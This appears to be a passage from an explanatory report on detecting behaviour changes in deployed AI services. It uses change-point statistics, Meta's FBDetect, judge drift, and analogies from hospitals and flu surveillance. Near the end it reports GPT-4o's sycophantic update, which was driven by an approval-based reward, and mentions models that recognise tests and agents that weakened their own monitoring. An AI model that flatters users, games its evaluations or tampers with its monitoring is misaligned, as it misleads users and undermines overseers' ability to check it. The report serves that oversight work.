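False alarms also affect whether people act on true ones. Wang and colleagues examined 486 code changes that ServiceLab had flagged before release and FBDetect flagged again afterwards. Developers had ignored the earlier warning in 482 cases, and in 262 of those the regression was real.

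### Outliers, temporary changes and level shifts

FBDetect's rule grew out of trial and error, but statisticians had already described the underlying problem. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, write the effect of a disturbance of size ω, k days after it begins, as

effect = ω × δ^k

When δ = 0, the disturbance affects only one observation and is called an additive outlier. When δ = 1, the effect is permanent and is called a level shift. Values in between give a temporary change that fades, for which the recommended value is δ = 0.7. A disturbance of 8 standard deviations would look like this.

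| Type | First day | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary change | 8 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Level shift | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The first day is the same in every row. Chen and Liu show that the estimated effects of each type are identical for the last observation in a series, so an analyst cannot tell from the data which type has just occurred and has to wait or find other evidence, such as a fixed probe or a deployment log.

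Smaller changes require a longer wait. If the baseline is known exactly and the days are independent, it takes about 6.2/w² further days to tell a lasting rise of w daily standard deviations from one that has already ended. This assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. The wait is one day for a rise of three standard deviations, about a week for one standard deviation, and 25 days for half a standard deviation.

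An outlier can also hide other changes by inflating the estimated noise. One remedy Chen and Liu tested is to estimate the standard deviation from the data points' median distance from their median, which a few extreme values hardly affect.

### Capping the influence of one value

Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, build the distinction into the change-point method itself. Their method divides a series into segments, each with its own level, and chooses the division with the lowest total cost:

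cost = Σ loss(distance of each value from its segment's level) + β × number of change points

The penalty β stops the method from adding a change point for every wiggle. The usual loss is the squared distance, d². Fearnhead and Rigaill recommend the biweight loss, which is the squared distance up to a cap:

loss = min(d², K²)

Suppose a chatbot's refusal rate over ten days, in standard deviations above the baseline and without noise, is

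0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4

Day 4 is a one-day fault, and a lasting shift begins on day 7. With β = 10 and K = 2, no value can add more than 4 to the cost, and the main options compare as follows.

| Change points | Cost with squared loss | Cost with capped loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 20 |
| At the shift only | 53.3 + 10 = 63.3 | 4 + 10 = **14** |
| Before and after the spike | 21.3 + 20 = 41.3 | 8 + 20 = 28 |
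| At the spike and the shift | 0 + 30 = **30** | 0 + 30 = 30 |

With squared loss, the total is lowest with three change points, two of which only isolate the spike, while with capped loss it is lowest with one, on the correct day. If the spike were 8,000 instead of 8, the capped-loss result would be the same. Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that with any loss that can grow without limit, a sufficiently extreme value forces a change point on each side of it. This applies even to absolute distance, which people often use because it is less sensitive to outliers than squared distance.

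The cap delays the detection of real shifts. They also prove that every segment must be longer than β divided by the largest possible loss, here 10/4 = 2.5 days. If the analyst reruns the method daily, it first reports the shift on day 9, the shift's third day, whereas squared loss would report it on day 7. A real fault that lasts only two days would never count as a change. In their analysis of readings from a drill hole, K was two standard deviations and β was 70 times the variance, so a segment needed at least 18 readings, and the method detected most changes after 21 to 27.

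Capping the daily values in a CUSUM is simpler. In the earlier example, a single day with 3% refusals set off the alarm. If the analyst caps each day's value at 3, that day adds only 2.5 to the sum, which is not enough to set off an alarm with a limit of 5. A lasting fault of the same size then takes three days to detect instead of one.

A run of bad days is also more likely to trigger a false alarm in a capped CUSUM than in the segment method. Three final values of 10, 30 and 18 after a quiet period have the same effect on a capped CUSUM as three values of 10. In the segment method, treating either set as outliers adds 12 to the total loss, while starting a new segment adds 18 for the scattered values and 10 for the equal ones, so only the equal ones count as a new level. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) adds the same capped loss to a faster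 method for live data.

### Two speeds of monitoring

Any filter for transient incidents delays the detection of lasting ones. Meta therefore runs two tests on the same platform, a quick one for large regressions and a slower one for small ones. The further wait in this table is the extra time FBDetect takes to check whether a change persists.

| Service | Smallest rise to report | Time between scans | Period searched for changes | Further wait |
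|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontFaaS, large rises | 3% | 30 minutes | 3 hours | None |
| FrontFaaS, small rises | 0.005% | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Python platform, large rises | 0.5% | 1 hour | 6 hours | None |
| Python platform, small rises | 0.03% | 4 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Invoicing, on 16 servers | 0.5% | 12 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

The difference comes from how much server time is wasted while waiting. On half a million servers, a 0.005% regression wastes about 150 server-hours in six hours, a small loss to accept to avoid a false alarm, while a 3% regression wastes 90,000. The invoicing service has to wait longest because its few servers produce little data, and most AI products are closer to it than to FrontFaaS in this respect.

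A short incident does little damage if it only wastes processor time, but a short run of harmful output from an AI service can do more. Grok's replies about "white genocide" in May 2025 stopped within a few hours, so a rule that required a change to last another six hours would probably have filtered them out as a passing incident. For harmful output, the operator needs an immediate alarm, even if it is sometimes false.

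A chatbot operator could combine a fast test with a slow one. If it scores 10,000 replies a day, or about 417 an hour, and 2% are normally refusals, the fast test could raise an alarm when an hour contains 23 or more refusals. If replies are independent, chance alone would trigger this alarm less than once in five years. A fault that raises refusals to 10% would almost certainly trigger it within the first full hour. The slow test is the daily CUSUM, either capped or followed by a "went away" check. It takes about six days or longer to detect a lasting rise to 2.2%.

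Some faults can escape both the fast and slow tests. If refusals double to 4% for two hours, the fast test will probably miss the increase, and the day's average rises only to 2.17%. Intermittent faults, such as Claude's token-selection fault, are even harder to catch because each pause looks like a recovery. An operator can guard against this by logging the incidents that the filter discards and running a slow test on the weekly count.

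## What the cases share and where comparisons with other fields fail

In all eight cases, a measurement changed, something other than the system could have caused the change, and some comparison could at least partly separate that cause's effect from the system's.

| Case | What moved | Main confounder | Comparison that separated them, or could have | What stayed unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
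| Claude, 2025 | Users' complaints | New usage limits | Short requests on the right and wrong servers in the same hours | How much worse the misrouted answers were |
| Claude Code, 2026 | One team's file reads per edit | The team's move to many parallel sessions | The same tasks with and without each change | The cause of the February decline |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Accuracy on primes, later the length of replies | A one-sided test set, then the season | Primes and composites separately, then many different dates | Why users found GPT-4 lazy that winter |
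| Grok, 2025–26 | Harmful posts | A surge in requests for such images | The same requests before and after each change | How far new safeguards, rather than fewer users, cut the harm in January |
| 189 endpoints | Token probabilities after "x" | Server noise | The same prompt on consecutive days, plus the provider's change log | What changed, and whether it affected users |
| Sepsis alerts, 2020 | Alerts per patient | Sicker patients and a new disease | Outcomes of untreated patients with the same predicted risk | How many of the extra alerts were false |
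| WATCH | Prediction errors | A mix shift | Past errors on similar inputs | How it would perform on a chatbot's traffic |
| FBDetect | Processor use per function | Transient incidents and moved code | Later values, and totals for related functions | How many real regressions it discarded |

Most of the comparisons in the fourth column keep the requests or patients similar while the system varies. To make them, the analyst needs to know which server, version, kind of request or kind of patient each number came from, which a daily total doesn't show. Meta's transient incidents are a partial exception, because waiting is often enough to show that a rise has ended.

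For the first five cases, the operator could probably supply much of the missing information. For instance, Anthropic could grade a sample of misrouted answers, and xAI could count the requests that Grok refused. Outsiders lack those records, and a better test on the public data would not replace them.

In the four chatbot cases, the first public warnings came from users, and at the University of Michigan, nurses complained. The automatic monitoring often measured something else, such as failed requests, or averaged the fault with too much healthy traffic to reveal it. So the earliest evidence tends to be complaints, which also rise in response to prices, usage limits and news coverage.

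### Factory charts and a service that keeps changing

A control chart compares current output with a normal state that engineers have observed long enough to know its average and spread. AI services may not stay in one state for that long. GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, had five major updates in its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Claude Code had ten releases in nine days in April 2026.

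Frequent releases limit what a comparison between versions can detect. If each version lasts n days, and the days are independent, the smallest change that an analyst has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(2/n) daily standard deviations

For the chatbot that refuses 2.0% of requests, with a daily standard deviation of 0.14 points, the smallest change that a comparison between versions can reliably detect is 0.07 points if versions last ten weeks and 0.21 points if they last one week. If every version lasts a single day, the refusal rate has to rise to about 2.55% before the comparison can reliably detect the change. The analyst can pool several releases to get more data, but then cannot tell which release caused the change.

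Many of the changes are also deliberate. A factory engineer who finds that the average has moved usually wants to move it back, but an alarm the day after a planned update may only show that the update had an effect. The alarm is more informative if the operator recorded beforehand which measurements the update should change and which it should not. Anthropic's instruction to keep messages short was meant to reduce their length but not to lower coding scores, so a drop in those scores was cause for alarm.

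The CUSUM can still catch unannounced changes between releases. It also works on quantities that no release should alter, such as the share of English questions whose answers contain Thai characters. That share should be close to zero under every version, so its baseline stays valid after an update.

Restarting the baseline at every release can hide a gradual decline, though. An operator who accepts a drop of up to one point in the success rate at each update could lose five points in a year without an alarm. A factory with a written specification avoids this because its reference is fixed. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to keep one old version running, or store its replies to a fixed set of tasks, and compare every new version with that old version as well as with its immediate predecessor.

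### Processor time and answer quality

Software monitoring measures quantities in fixed units. A second of processor time on a given machine is the same in January and in June, so Meta could express a regression as a number of wasted servers and decide whether it was worth an engineer's time.

Answer quality has no agreed unit. Suppose one version of a chatbot gives 100 needless refusals and 2 harmful answers in 10,000 replies, and the next version gives 50 needless refusals and 4 harmful answers. If a harmful answer is as bad as 10 needless refusals, the total falls from 120 to 90, so the update was an improvement. If it is as bad as 50, the total rises from 200 to 250, so the update made the chatbot worse. A change-point test can date the change in either total, but people have to choose the weight.

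Parts of the comparison with software hold. Operators can count some chatbot failures as they would software errors, such as code that doesn't run or replies that break a required format, and they can measure tokens used per completed task. Measuring small groups separately helps for the same reason it helps Meta, as does filtering out transient incidents if they are harmless. For everything else, operators mostly rely on an AI judge, whose scale can also change.

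### Judges that change

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter, in which case a single correction might be enough. They had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals, so any lasting difference in the scores came from the judge.

| Judge replaced | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Share of the top 30% that changed | Main problem |
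|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 by 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% | The scale shifted |
| Gemma 3 by 4 | 0.11 lower, possibly by chance | 39% | The ranking changed |
| Mistral Small 3.1 by 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 93% of proposals got the same score |

Two of the three new judges were more lenient. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations. An operator therefore cannot assume whether a new judge will be more lenient or stricter.

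The turnover figures overstate the effect of the replacement, because a judge's top 30% also changes when it scores the same proposals twice. Zhang and Yang estimate that the new version added 12 percentage points to this ordinary turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The replacement therefore changed Gemma's selection most, although Gemma's average moved least.

Gemma is also the hardest case for a dashboard, because the differences between its versions nearly cancel in the average. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. An operator who checked only the average would conclude that the judge had hardly changed, but the new judge's scores would exaggerate the next change in the quality of replies. The new version was better at separating sound proposals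 from flawed ones, so even a switch to a better judge can make new scores incomparable with old ones.

Mistral's judge failed differently. Its final scores became nearly constant, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal and the number of defects it listed still distinguished good proposals from bad. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the same version distinguished good from bad normally on a set of 48 code reviews. A judge's record on other material is therefore a poor guide, and an operator has to test a new judge on the material it will grade.

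Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge before use with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items. The operator first checks whether the scores still vary and rejects the judge if they do not. The operator then regrades old material if the ranking has changed by more than a repeat run would change it, or recalibrates if only the scale has shifted. The check gave plausible diagnoses for two later replacements, but Zhang and Yang settled the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so it needs more tests on judges they did not choose.

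Recalibration is only a partial repair. For Qwen, a correction fitted to a few dozen proposals removed most of the average shift, but even one fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores had changed. Recalibrated scores may be good enough for charting weekly averages, as long as the mix of replies stays similar, but they aren't good enough for finding individual bad replies.

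Regrading old replies with the new judge is more reliable. Suppose January's replies averaged 0.80 under the old judge and July's averaged 0.74 under the new one. If January's stored replies average 0.75 under the new judge, the service's average fell by 0.01 and the change of judge accounts for the other 0.05. Because one judge has graded both months, this works even if the two judges rank replies differently. It doesn't work if the new judge gives almost everything the same score.

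Some judges change without notice, and then nobody knows when to regrade. Li's fixed set of human-graded replies addresses this, but only with enough checks, and an operator who monitors the product more closely must also check the judge more often. In one simulation, the judge became harsher while the product stayed the same. With 50 stored replies and one check for every 20 new items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on another, because the harsher grades reached the main chart long before enough stored replies had been regraded. With 200 stored replies and a check every five items, it made this error in none of the runs on one dataset and five on the other.

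The older tools did poorly on subtle changes of this kind. Li also ran Page–Hinkley, a close relative of the CUSUM, on the stored-reply scores, with a threshold set for a similar false-alarm limit. Page–Hinkley detected a slightly more lenient judge in 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other, while the anytime-valid test detected it in 97% and 83%. A different allowance might have narrowed the gap.

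Pinning the judge's version prevents silent updates, but *PromptOps* (2026) points out that even an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people when the cases it grades change. A judge that was reliable on coding questions may be unreliable on the medical questions that new users bring. A set of replies stored before those users arrived would not reveal this, because the judge still grades those replies as it always did. The operator has to keep adding recent replies with fresh human grades to the set, while retaining some old ones to detect changes in the judge itself.

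### Hospitals and simultaneous updates

Comparisons of hospitals or surgeons rely on having many of them. If deaths rise at one hospital and not at twenty similar ones, a national cause is unlikely. Hospitals also adopt new software at different times, as they did with the second version of Epic's sepsis model. OpenAI, by contrast, began its April 2025 update of GPT-4o on a Thursday and finished it the next day.

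Once everyone has the new version, adding users doesn't remove the uncertainty about outside events. Suppose that news and seasons typically move everybody's failure rate by 1 percentage point from one week to the next, and that each user's own rate also varies by 20 points. For 100,000 users who all get an update together, the before-and-after comparison has a standard error of

√(1² + 20²/100,000) = 1.0 point

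Almost all of it comes from the shared movement, so ten million users would do no better. If the operator instead keeps 10,000 randomly chosen users on the old version, the shared movement cancels and the standard error is

20 × √(1/10,000 + 1/90,000) = 0.2 points

An AI operator that keeps some users on the old version can run a much better experiment than most hospitals could. It can assign thousands of users at random, while a hospital study may cover two dozen hospitals that chose for themselves when to switch. An operator that updates everyone within a day loses this comparison group, but it could choose a slower rollout.

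Some natural comparison groups remain after a full rollout. Serving paths, subscription types and cloud platforms may get a change at different times, as happened with Claude Code's effort setting. Customers who have pinned their software to an older model version are another possible control, although they probably differ from customers who always use the newest.

Users are also less independent of one another than patients in different hospitals, because they copy one another's prompts. Risk adjustment transfers more easily, because it needs only a prediction of how hard each request is. But a chatbot request rarely has an outcome as clear as whether a patient survived.

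### Google Flu Trends and users who read the news

Disease surveillance has the longest experience with measurements that depend on what the public is worried about. Google Flu Trends used the number of searches for certain terms to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers had chosen the terms from 50 million candidates to match only 1,152 data points, so some of them matched the flu season without having much to do with flu. Google updated the system after it missed the 2009 pandemic, but in the 2012–13 season its estimate was more than double the figure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

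Alarming news coverage that winter, the usual explanation, may have contributed by leading healthy people to search for flu. But it does not fully explain the errors, because the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011, and no panic lasted for those two years. The updated model had also handled earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu.

Changes to the search engine are a more likely cause of the persistent error. Google reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. It began suggesting additional search terms in 2011 and, in early 2012, showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both features could lead people with an ordinary cold to search for flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the system's errors. The evidence is circumstantial because Google never published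 the 45 terms the system used, so nobody outside the company could rerun it.

Chatbots have both problems. When people read that a chatbot has got worse, some test it. Suppose it fails on 5% of questions, and in a normal week one user in 1,000 complains. After a news story, 2% of users each ask three test questions and report any failure. The chance of at least one failure in three is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, so the story adds 2.9 complaints per 1,000 users. Complaints almost quadruple, although the chatbot fails as often as before. Many of the complaints will quote the same question, which makes them look like independent confirmation.

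The operator can change the mix of requests, as Google did, by changing what the product invites people to ask. A photo-editing button or a list of suggested questions can bring in thousands of requests that people would not otherwise have made. An analyst who assumes the mix changes only for reasons outside the company would miss this, so the release log has to include changes to buttons and menus.

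Flu surveillance experts combined a fast but biased signal with a slow and reliable one. Official flu figures arrive late, but even three-week-old figures predicted current flu better than Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from searches. A model based on past official figures had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the search data still added useful information once the official figures had corrected its bias. Google Flu Trends' error in one week also helped to predict its error in the next, so part of the bias was easy to remove.

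For a chatbot, complaints could be the fast signal and a small weekly sample of human-graded replies the slow one. If complaints quadruple while the grades stay level, publicity becomes a more likely explanation, though a fault that affects few users could produce the same pattern. The operator can also give more weight to complaints about conversations from before the news appeared, since nobody had those conversations to test a rumour.

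Laboratory tests can establish whether a patient has influenza regardless of news coverage. This advantage is hard to reproduce when monitoring a chatbot, because the people who grade its replies may have read the same news story as everyone else, which could bias their grades. They should therefore grade old and new replies mixed together, without knowing which are which.

### An update that users preferred

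A chart for detecting declines works only if the measurement gets worse when the behaviour does. That condition did not hold for OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about its tone and style, since nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. No release test measured it either. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

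| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Rollout begins |
| Friday 25 April | Rollout complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and edits the system's instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Return to the earlier version begins, taking about 24 hours |

The user trial had a concurrent control, so it handled seasons, news and changes in traffic no worse than any method in the table of cases. It still produced the wrong result because it measured whether people liked the replies. For example, if users approve of 70% of ordinary replies and 80% of flattering ones, an update that raises the share of flattering replies from 5% to 30% raises approval from 70.5% to 73%. A CUSUM set to detect falling approval stays near zero, and more data only makes the apparent improvement more certain.

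The same kind of feedback had also helped train the model. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial individually. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice has improved. The processor time that Meta monitors doesn't have this problem, because a program can't get a better reading by running more slowly.

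Two-sided charts are a partial remedy because they also flag unexplained improvements, which are evidence of a change too. A better remedy is to measure the suspected harm directly, using a test that plays no part in training. An operator could send each version of the model the same bad business plan 500 times and count how often the model praises it. This works only for harms that someone has thought of, which is why the testers' vague discomfort was valuable. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and says it will block a release on testers' judgement even when the user trials look good.

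Fixed tests have a further weakness with no counterpart in patients or servers, because some recent models can recognise a test and agents have occasionally altered their own monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges test recognition as a limit on its 2026 evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, and Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes the altered monitoring.

OpenAI recognised the problem within about three days of starting the rollout. The update reached everyone, so unaffected users did not dilute the signal, and the change in manner was obvious in ordinary conversations. An update that made the model slightly more flattering, or flattering only to people in distress, could have lasted much longer.

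### The case for ordinary software engineering

One could object that most of this is unnecessary because the best-understood failures were ordinary software faults. The record offers considerable support for this objection. Operators have named nine causes for the behaviour shifts in Claude, Claude Code and Grok. Five were plain faults: three in Claude's servers, a bug that erased Claude Code's reasoning, and an update that added old instructions to Grok. Two were edits to Grok's instructions that bypassed approval, and two were deliberate changes to Claude Code that did more harm than Anthropic expected. All nine involved code, settings or instructions rather than a retrained model.

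Conventional tests might have caught several of these cases. Anthropic had known since December 2024 that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token. This happened because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could give different results for which token was most likely. The repair exposed a deeper bug. Once engineers had isolated it, they could reproduce it with a short program that gave wrong results on the TPU but correct ones on an ordinary processor. An automated test comparing the two kinds of chip would not have needed users, a baseline or a judge, but it would have had to include the batch sizes that triggered the bug.

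The bug in Claude Code is less encouraging. It got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff, and Anthropic then needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code changes, with access to the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This test covered only one known bug, and Anthropic did not say how many false warnings the newer model would give on sound code.

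Exact checks should come first wherever a fault leaves something that a program can verify exactly. For example, a program can verify that a short request went to the right server, that earlier reasoning is still in the conversation, or that the instructions in use match the approved copy. These checks give immediate answers and are unaffected by mix shifts. Two of Grok's three incidents in 2025 began with an unapproved edit, which comparing the instructions with the approved copy would have revealed before the first reply.

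They don't help when every component works as designed. The GPT-4o update had no faulty code, and Anthropic's length instruction did what it was written to do. The tally of nine causes probably also exaggerates the share of ordinary faults, because those are easier to find than subtle effects of training. The unexplained cases, such as GPT-4's brief answers in late 2023, may include more of these subtle effects.
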